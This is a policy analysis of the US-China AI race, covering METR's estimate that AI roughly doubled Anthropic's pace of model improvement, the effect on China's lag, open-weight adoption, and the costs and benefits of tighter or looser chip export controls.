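The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

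The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
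| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two reasons why the last figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

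To double the overall pace, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Models improve partly because labs train them with more compute and partly because methods get better. Suppose each had supplied half of the earlier progress. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

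0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Testing ideas also takes compute, so tripling the pace at which methods improve takes more than three times the labour. If labour and research compute matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour when compute is fixed, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and puts the initial speed-up in labour at four to nine times. She thinks it may be about ten times by now, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

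Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much credit. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and METR's point about training compute doesn't rule that out. Counting that extra research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. In Greenblatt's equation, tripling the pace of software progress takes a 7.4-fold increase in labour alone, or a threefold increase in both labour and research compute.

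Even if Tadepalli is right, the argument for compute still holds, because a lab without spare chips can't easily repeat an acceleration that comes largely from extra research chips.

### How far the METR evidence goes

METR studied one company, and its figures cover tasks with clear answers, on benchmarks that Anthropic's models have nearly saturated. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

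Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the assessment, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The redactions matter most for the claim that acceleration will compound. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. One year of acceleration at one company is weak evidence for that extrapolation, but it is a good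 reason to expect compute to become more valuable.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the earlier pace of progress. Cotra judged from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said in its amended share-offering filing in November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

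### What a faster frontier would do to China's lag

At the frontier's earlier pace, a seven-month lag means a gap of about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. The gap would be about 11 points if the frontier moved 1.4 times as fast, and about 16 if it moved twice as fast. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart.

The lag in months would also grow if Chinese labs couldn't speed up their research as much as American ones. Chinese labs have research agents too, and Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, so American models may also be speeding up Chinese research. But a lab can use its newest model internally before releasing it, when rivals can't yet distil it or use it for their own research. Having more chips also lets a lab run more copies of its model.

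Anthropic's paper describes a scenario in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028. It assumes that Washington stops China from smuggling chips, using foreign data centres and distilling American models. The range is plausible under those conditions, since a tenfold compute gap could by itself produce a lag of one to two years.

Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends, because they would weaken competitors that sell similar products for much less. It also argues that the lead helps with safety, because a close race pushes companies to release models without proper precautions. That may be true, but a lead helps with safety only if the leader uses some of it to slow down.

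### The two loops

The fullest argument that usage matters more comes from Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong argues that China's open-weight models and its factories each create a feedback loop, and that these loops strengthen each other.

The digital loop starts when a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights. Developers adapt the model and publish their own versions, which attract more developers and give other labs something to build on. By the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. ByteDance made one of them, a small video-captioning model that became the site's most downloaded model late that year. Alibaba had already paid for the initial training, so ByteDance did not have to.

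The physical loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A company uses AI on its production line, collects data about the results, improves the model, then uses it for more of the work. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI checks quality using high-definition cameras. The system cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Beijing encourages this loop with subsidies, a national register of public data and accounting rules that let companies record data as an asset.

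A factory can adapt a small open-weight model to one task in days and run it on cheap hardware. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most of the subtasks in agent systems at between a tenth and a thirtieth of the cost of large ones. If most of AI's industrial value comes from small models, controls on advanced chips won't limit it, because a camera that checks for faulty parts doesn't need an H100.

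Luong also expects China to gain influence over standards. If developers everywhere start from Chinese models, Chinese labs will shape the designs, data formats and security of systems outside China, which may also inherit the models' censorship.

The physical loop could change the race most in robotics. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. According to Luong, many Chinese researchers think that AGI is more likely to come from systems that learn by acting in the physical world than from ever-larger language models. If they are right, the American compute lead would matter less, though no work on robots has yet confirmed their view.

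### Does usage bring money and data?

Chinese labs earn little from the use of their models when other companies run them and keep most or all of what customers pay. Leading Chinese firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, and Chan says closed models have made American companies far more successful at earning revenue directly. A usage lead could turn into a compute lead through revenue, which pays for chips. That link is weak for China because its labs earn little and can't freely buy the best chips with what they earn.

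Chinese labs could fix the first problem by closing their models. Anthropic wrote in May that they seemed to be moving that way with their best ones. Since then, Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3 and Zhipu has published those of GLM-5.3, so the shift is far from complete. Closing the models would also weaken the digital loop, which depends on publishing them.

Usage data goes to whoever runs the model. When an American provider runs a DeepSeek model, the provider receives the customers' requests and DeepSeek learns nothing from them. DeepSeek receives requests only through its own servers and apps. Alibaba can study the public derivatives of Qwen, but so can OpenAI, which has more chips to put what it finds to use.

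The problem with factory data is that it may not be much use elsewhere. Pictures of faults on one production line should improve the next inspection model for that line, but they may do little for a factory that makes something else, and the owner has good reason not to share them. Tang Jie of Zhipu wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was scattered and had become a leading bottleneck. The Guangdong factory shows that AI can save a manufacturer money, but not that the savings grow with each round of data, as the physical loop requires.

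### Do users stay?

So far, customers seem to switch labs easily. On OpenRouter, the leading American labs lost more than half of their share of tokens in a year. DeepSeek's share of tokens from open-weight models nearly quadrupled between March and November 2026, mostly by taking share from other Chinese labs. A developer on a platform like OpenRouter can switch models by changing a name in the request, so Chinese labs could lose these customers as fast as they won them.

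Meta's experience suggests that wide use of a model does not guarantee a lasting standard and can help competitors. Its Llama models were once the usual choice for developers who wanted open weights, but Alibaba's Qwen overtook them. By late 2025, Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next major model closed, partly because it believed Chinese labs had used Llama to improve their own models.

Companies that have adapted a model with their own data find it harder to switch, because they would have to adapt the new model and test the result. But the digital loop works because adapting a model is quick and cheap, and that applies to the new model too.

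However, DeepSeek's usage kept growing after it raised prices in August, which is some evidence that its customers don't choose it only for the lowest price. It was still far cheaper than the leading American models, so the increase was a weak test of whether customers would stay if prices rose further.

### Whose economy benefits?

Most of the economic gain from a cheap model probably goes to the people who use it. Airbnb runs much of its customer service on Qwen because the model is fast and inexpensive. That counts toward China's usage share, but the savings go to an American company. American businesses can use Claude for difficult work and DeepSeek for routine work, and the more they save, the more the American economy gains from China's usage lead.

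AI usage within China would help its economy most, but the evidence on that usage is mixed and getting old. Luong cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though Microsoft had less complete data for China. Official figures for tokens processed in China have risen steeply since then, but tokens are a poor measure of economic gain because so many of them come from agents rereading text.

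Compute could also limit the gains from adoption. Small inspection models and efficient language models need few chips. But if large agents that reason for hours do the most valuable work, the number of chips in a country will limit how much of that work it can do. Compute and adoption would then partly overlap as advantages, because adoption would need compute.

American companies also remain strong in physical AI. Chan names Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving technology and rates American robot software among the best in the world. He expects China's advantage to be in mass-producing robots, which depends far more on its suppliers of batteries, sensors and motors than on how many developers use its language models.

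### When American chips spread Chinese models

The Trump administration wants the world to use both American chips and American models. Bresnick and his co-authors point out that success in exporting the chips can undermine adoption of the models. The American chips now going into data centres in Latin America, the Middle East and South-East Asia can run Chinese models as easily as American ones. Wider use of Chinese models increases China's soft power, earns its labs some revenue and helps Beijing towards its goal of becoming the leading supplier of AI, particularly to poorer countries.

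November's rule on remote access leaves this dilemma in place, because it restricts Chinese customers and not Chinese models.

The United States benefits more from this arrangement, at least for now. Nvidia earns money on every chip sold and the cloud companies on every hour rented, and Washington keeps its influence over who can buy the next generation of chips. A Chinese model on Huawei chips would give the United States neither benefit. Anthropic fears something close to this in its second scenario for 2028, in which Huawei and Alibaba data centres win customers in poorer countries with cheap models and hardware that are good enough. Huawei can't supply those customers today because it can't meet demand in China.

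Banning American cloud providers from hosting Chinese models would do little to stop their spread, since anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere. It would also raise costs for American companies that use the models.

Chan instead suggests that Washington compete by offering American labs financial or other incentives to publish strong open-weight models alongside their closed ones, so that customers who want to run a model themselves have a good American choice. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia already publish some open-weight models. Luong suggests that Congress could direct a federal standards agency to work on common technical standards and tests before Chinese models become the default.

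Incentives for open models are probably the more useful idea, but the subsidy might have to be large because the labs with the best models earn their money by keeping them closed. Any American model with published weights would also be available to Chinese labs, as Llama was.

### Military use

Public evidence about military AI is thin, and little of it concerns market share. Anthropic says the Chinese military is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. These purchases show interest, but they don't show how well the systems work. An army needs a model's weights and enough chips to run them, so it gains nothing directly from the model's popularity with foreign programmers. Open weights are available to every army.

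The advantage of being first is clearest in cyber operations. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have looked for those bugs before anyone fixed them. In government tests, some of the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so the American lead gives defenders a head start of a few months. Anthropic expects a government to be able to deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. That is believable for software, but much less so for weapons that need new hardware, testing and training.

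### Evidence that would favour each view

Current evidence favors the view that the compute lead matters more, mainly because several steps in the argument for usage are weak. Nobody has yet shown that an AI lead compounds from one generation of models to the next. The following observations would help settle the question.

| Observation | Which view it would favour |
|---|---|
| The Chinese lag grows beyond a year on tests the labs didn't choose | Compute |
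| Evaluators find acceleration at other labs, and most of it at those with the most research compute | Compute |
| Developers abandon Chinese models within weeks when a cheaper American open-weight model appears | Compute, because the usage lead would have proved temporary |
| American progress slows as new ideas get harder to find, and Chinese labs stay about six months behind | Usage |
| Chinese labs' revenue grows much faster than American labs' and pays for more chips | Usage |
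| Customers stay with Chinese models at prices close to American ones | Usage |
| Chinese factories that share data improve faster than similar factories elsewhere | Usage, through the physical loop |
| A robotics lab with few chips reaches abilities that larger language models lack | Usage, through the physical loop |

Outsiders can already follow the lag, prices and market shares. Research acceleration and factory data are harder to observe because the companies with the evidence have commercial reasons to keep it private. An assessment like METR's at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would probably be the most informative next step, particularly if it separated the contribution of AI agents from that of extra research compute.

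## What would tighter or looser controls do to the compute gap?

Strict enforcement of US export controls would roughly double the American compute lead in 2027, to about 12 times what Chinese companies can use. A looser policy would let the lead shrink to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. By then, the number of chips China can make will matter about as much as the number it can buy or rent. Neither policy would stop companies outside China from running Chinese models.

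### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two policies. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies keep using American AI chips remotely but steers that business to the big US cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for Nvidia's H200. Rhodium tests each policy with a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production. It thinks both policies, even the transactional one, require an end to smuggling and unregulated rental.

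The table shows how many times as much compute the United States would have.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

These ratios compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In Pilz and Khan's figures for the end of 2026, the United States has 11 times as much installed compute as China, and about a third of the compute Chinese companies use is abroad. Those companies can therefore use 1.5 times the compute installed in China, so the ratio on the same basis is about 7 to 1 (11 ÷ 1.5), close to the 6 to 1 at the start of Rhodium's strict scenario. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, the ratio would return to 11 to 1. The loss of foreign rental therefore probably explains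 more than half of the doubling in 2027.

Chinese factories matter more in the later years because new production lines take years to build. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030 under either policy. Under strict enforcement, China would have about 6 units with weak production and 20 with strong production. Under the transactional policy, it would have 20 or 33. Strong production therefore adds 13 or 14 units under either policy, and access to American chips adds about the same. The ratio of US to Chinese compute changes much more under strict enforcement, falling from 17 to 5 rather than from 5 to 3, because the extra production is added to a much smaller total.

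Rhodium's strong expansion scenario looks very optimistic next to Epoch AI's forecasts. If Nvidia's output reached 100 million H100e a year in 2028 and then stopped growing, and three-quarters of it went to American data centres, the United States would have about 300 million H100e at the end of 2030, even without Google's and Amazon's chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei, China would have roughly 40 million, counting other Chinese chipmakers and the chips it already has, which makes the ratio 7 or 8 to 1. A ratio of 5 to 1 under strict enforcement would require even faster growth in China or a slower build-out in America.

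Two of Rhodium's outcomes for 2030 have the same 5-to-1 ratio but would give Washington very different degrees of control over China's compute. Under the transactional policy, American cloud companies would own much of that compute, and the US government could cut it off. Under strict enforcement with strong Chinese production, nearly all of it would be Chinese chips in China. The ratio under the transactional policy also counts some chips twice, since a chip in Virginia that ByteDance rents adds to both countries' totals.

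Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled mix of the two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and different advisers gain and lose influence over the president.

### The case for tighter controls

Even a small leak matters a lot, because China makes so few chips of its own. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) forecast that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300e in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much new compute as China that year. If smugglers diverted 4% of the American chips, the ratio would fall to about 12:

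6.89 million × 4% ≈ 276,000

Those 276,000 B300e exceed the forecast output of all of China's factories. Epoch AI's later estimates put both countries' output higher and would give a ratio of a little over 20 to 1 with no leaks. The point about leaks still holds.

The think tank, which also published Pilz and Khan's study, wants Washington to keep powerful chips out of China in the short term. In the long term, it wants to stop China from expanding its own chip production, mainly by banning all exports to China of the deep ultraviolet immersion machines that advanced chips need. A countrywide ban would be easier to enforce than a ban on particular factories, which would let a factory that makes ordinary chips buy a machine and pass it on to a banned one. The think tank also wants the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) enforced more strictly. If Rhodium is right about the later years,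 these equipment and memory controls will eventually matter more than the rules on finished chips.

American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* proposes similar bans on chips and equipment, along with a bigger enforcement budget, technology to verify chips' locations, and secure channels for reporting violations. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. They also note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If a policy closed every foreign route but left that one open, the rentals would mostly move to the United States.

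### Does selling an H200 cost the United States compute?

BIS requires exporters of H200s to certify that sales to China won't reduce supply for American customers. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) tests that condition separately for chips Nvidia has already made and for new ones.

The public evidence that selling existing chips to China would take them from American buyers is weak. Nvidia had up to 950,000 H200s available in March 2026, and customers outside China had mostly moved on to newer models. Quarterly sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in late 2024 to 23,000 at the end of 2025. But cloud customers were still renting every H200 they could get, and the typical rental price had risen from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. At a low enough price, some American company would probably have wanted the unsold chips.

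For new chips, the evidence is strong. An H200 competes with newer chips for TSMC's factories, for packaging and for HBM, and all three were sold out. The clearest trade-off is with Nvidia's B200, which uses the same kind of memory stack. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would supply 75,000 B200s. A B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power:

0.75 × 2.3 ≈ 1.7

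The United States would therefore lose about 1.7 units of compute for every unit China gained. This estimate assumes that memory suppliers can't increase their output at all and that all the B200s would have gone to American customers. Nvidia's behaviour supports the general argument that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American customers. When Beijing was slow to approve H200 imports in March, Nvidia moved production capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

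Displacement has little effect on the ratio of American to Chinese compute, however. Suppose Nvidia made a million extra H200s for China. Without them, China would have 3.7 million H100e at the end of 2026 and the United States about 41 million, a ratio of about 11. China's gain alone would reduce the ratio to about 8.7, and the American loss of 1.7 million H100e would reduce it only a little further, to 8.4. Displacement is mainly a reason for American companies to object to the sales, since what China receives matters much more to the gap.

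The argument also holds only while the shortage lasts. CNAS reports that TSMC's chief executive expects supply to meet demand in 2027, while the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could continue until 2030. The argument hardly applies to the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, because manufacturers can't reuse the parts of a finished H200 to make a B200.

### Controls and a slower American pace

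Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants controls for a further reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposes evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that Washington should pursue talks with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls".

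The two policies go together because an American slowdown gives Chinese labs time to catch up. If China trails by seven months and keeps up its pace, American labs would lose their lead by delaying seven months or more. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The present lead doesn't allow that much time, but the lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's scenario for 2028 would.

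An American slowdown might also slow China directly. If Chinese labs rely heavily on the outputs of American models, they will have less to learn from when American companies release new models less often. The essay *America First* presents this as speculation and proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on what American models could already do. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic describes make some dependence likely, but nobody has measured it.

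Others doubt that controls can gain enough time. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also makes slowing down conditional on China showing similar restraint.

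Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual agreement. This complicates Amodei's plan, because a threat persuades only if the other side gains by complying, and Beijing would gain little from a slowdown that left every existing control in place.

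### The case for selling more

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long opposed strict controls. He argued while lobbying Trump to allow H20 sales in 2025 that America is better off if China depends on US-designed chips than if it has none, according to Phenomenal World (2025). According to Rhodium, he also sees AI systems that help build their successors as an ordinary step in AI development. If he is right, a temporary compute lead is worth less than a lasting hold on the Chinese market.

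David Sacks, who has advised Trump on technology, has also argued against leaving the Chinese market to Huawei. The administration says H200 sales will increase American chipmakers' market share while preserving the US hardware lead, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). RealClearMarkets (2026) published a broader argument that the country whose chips, cloud platforms and software the world uses will have an advantage over its rivals.

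Selling China a million H200s at the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each would also bring in $27 billion, of which the US government would take about $6.8 billion at its 25% rate. But if the shortage means Nvidia can sell everything its suppliers produce, new chips for China would replace other sales and add little revenue. Sales to China would add much more only if Nvidia sold chips it already has or waited until the shortage ended.

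As a compromise, AI Frontiers proposes limiting sales according to America's lead in total compute instead of keeping Chinese buyers one generation of chips behind. Suppose Washington wanted to keep at least a 10-to-1 lead in installed compute. With 41 million H100e in the United States, China could have up to 4.1 million, so Nvidia could sell China about 400,000 H200s. The existing rule caps sales at half of what American customers receive, which the Institute for Progress estimates would allow up to a million. A limit on total compute fits the stated goal better, but Washington would need to know how much compute China has. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled compute alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, a range much wider than the quota.

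### Would sales keep China dependent?

The dependence argument requires that Chinese companies buy American chips, and that Huawei sells fewer as a result.

Looser US rules won't narrow the gap much while Beijing blocks most imports of American chips. Chinese companies want the chips. They had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, and H200 servers later tripled in price in China. But Beijing has let in only a small fraction of the chips Washington approved. Jordamøn (2026) argues in *Two Can Play at That Game* that years of American restrictions taught Beijing to avoid American chips. Looser rules on remote access may do more to narrow the gap, because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad without importing them.

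Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so American competition would take few sales from it in the near term. Even if Chinese companies received a million H200s, they would probably still buy every Ascend that Huawei could make. The Institute for Progress estimated in 2025 that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for making advanced processor dies, after adjusting for quality. Reportedly, only 5 to 20% of Huawei's AI chips come out working, compared with a likely 60 to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei is also short of memory, and it has shelved exports because it can't satisfy customers at home.

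Self-reliance was already Chinese policy before the controls, and Anthropic notes that Beijing had launched its main chip programmes years earlier. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting US chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. If he is right, selling US chips to China would give it more compute now without making it much more dependent on them later.

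The argument for sales is more plausible over a longer period. Controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers a home market, which makes it safer to invest in factories and gives programmers a reason to improve Huawei's software. Those investments could matter by 2030, when Chinese production has its largest effect in Rhodium's scenarios. But Beijing can guarantee a home market itself, and is already doing so by blocking H200s.

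China's dependence on American compute also gives Washington more leverage when the supply can be withdrawn. An H200 sold to China will work for years whatever the United States does next, while a cloud company can end a rental in a day. Anyone who wants leverage should therefore prefer rentals through American companies to sales, as in Rhodium's transactional scenario.

### Do controls make Chinese labs more efficient?

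A third group thinks chip controls miss much of what makes Chinese AI competitive. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that Chinese companies have responded by improving their designs, so their progress depends less on how much hardware they have. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and wants Washington to combine narrow restrictions with steady investment in American innovation.

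The chip shortage has probably pushed Chinese labs to become more efficient, and DeepSeek's methods are the best evidence of this. But that doesn't mean the controls have backfired, because more chips also help labs find better methods, as Anthropic argues. The controls would have helped China overall only if the shortage led its labs to methods they couldn't have found with more chips, and those methods were worth more than the lost compute. Chinese executives keep asking for chips, so they evidently don't think this has happened.

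### Allies, retaliation and enforcement

Tighter controls take business from American allies and partners. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Since the new rule on remote access, Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues add that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Some of those data centres will find other customers because computing power is scarce, but their owners have learned that the US government can change the rules after they invest.

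That could hurt the United States as well. CNAS argues that American AI companies need data centres in friendly countries because they can't get enough capacity at home. Goujon and colleagues think the United States can match China's industrial scale only by pooling demand and production with its allies. A complete ban on immersion lithography machines would also depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make the machines and would lose their sales to China.

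China can retaliate, and Washington has backed down before. In November 2025 it suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies as part of a truce in which China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals needed to make many weapons and electronic products. The United States can find other suppliers, but opening mines and refineries takes years, and until then China can respond to each new control by hurting American industry.

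Strict enforcement would also need a much larger agency. City Journal reports that the hardware seized in a single smuggling case is typically worth more than BIS's annual enforcement budget, and that the administration has asked for a 77% increase in the agency's budget. Both CNAS and American Compass recommend location verification, which would reduce the need for inspectors. In one version, a chip replies to a request from a trusted server, and the delay shows the maximum distance between them. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within two milliseconds of its request, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away and can't be in China. This would catch smuggling but not unlawful rental, because it shows where the chip is, not who is using it.

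### What controls can and can't reach

Controls affect training and research most, because a lab needs many chips for both before it has a model to release. Controls also limit how many people and agents Chinese companies can serve at home, particularly if the most valuable work needs large models that run for hours. The effects of controls appear slowly because chips already in China keep running.

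Once a lab has published a model's weights, the controls don't stop companies outside China from running it. Chinese models could therefore have a large share of tokens even with a 17-to-1 US lead in compute, as long as Chinese labs still had enough chips to train models people wanted.

Washington has more power over closed models than over open weights, which nobody can restrict once thousands of people have downloaded them. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum. That can work because Anthropic decides who may use them.
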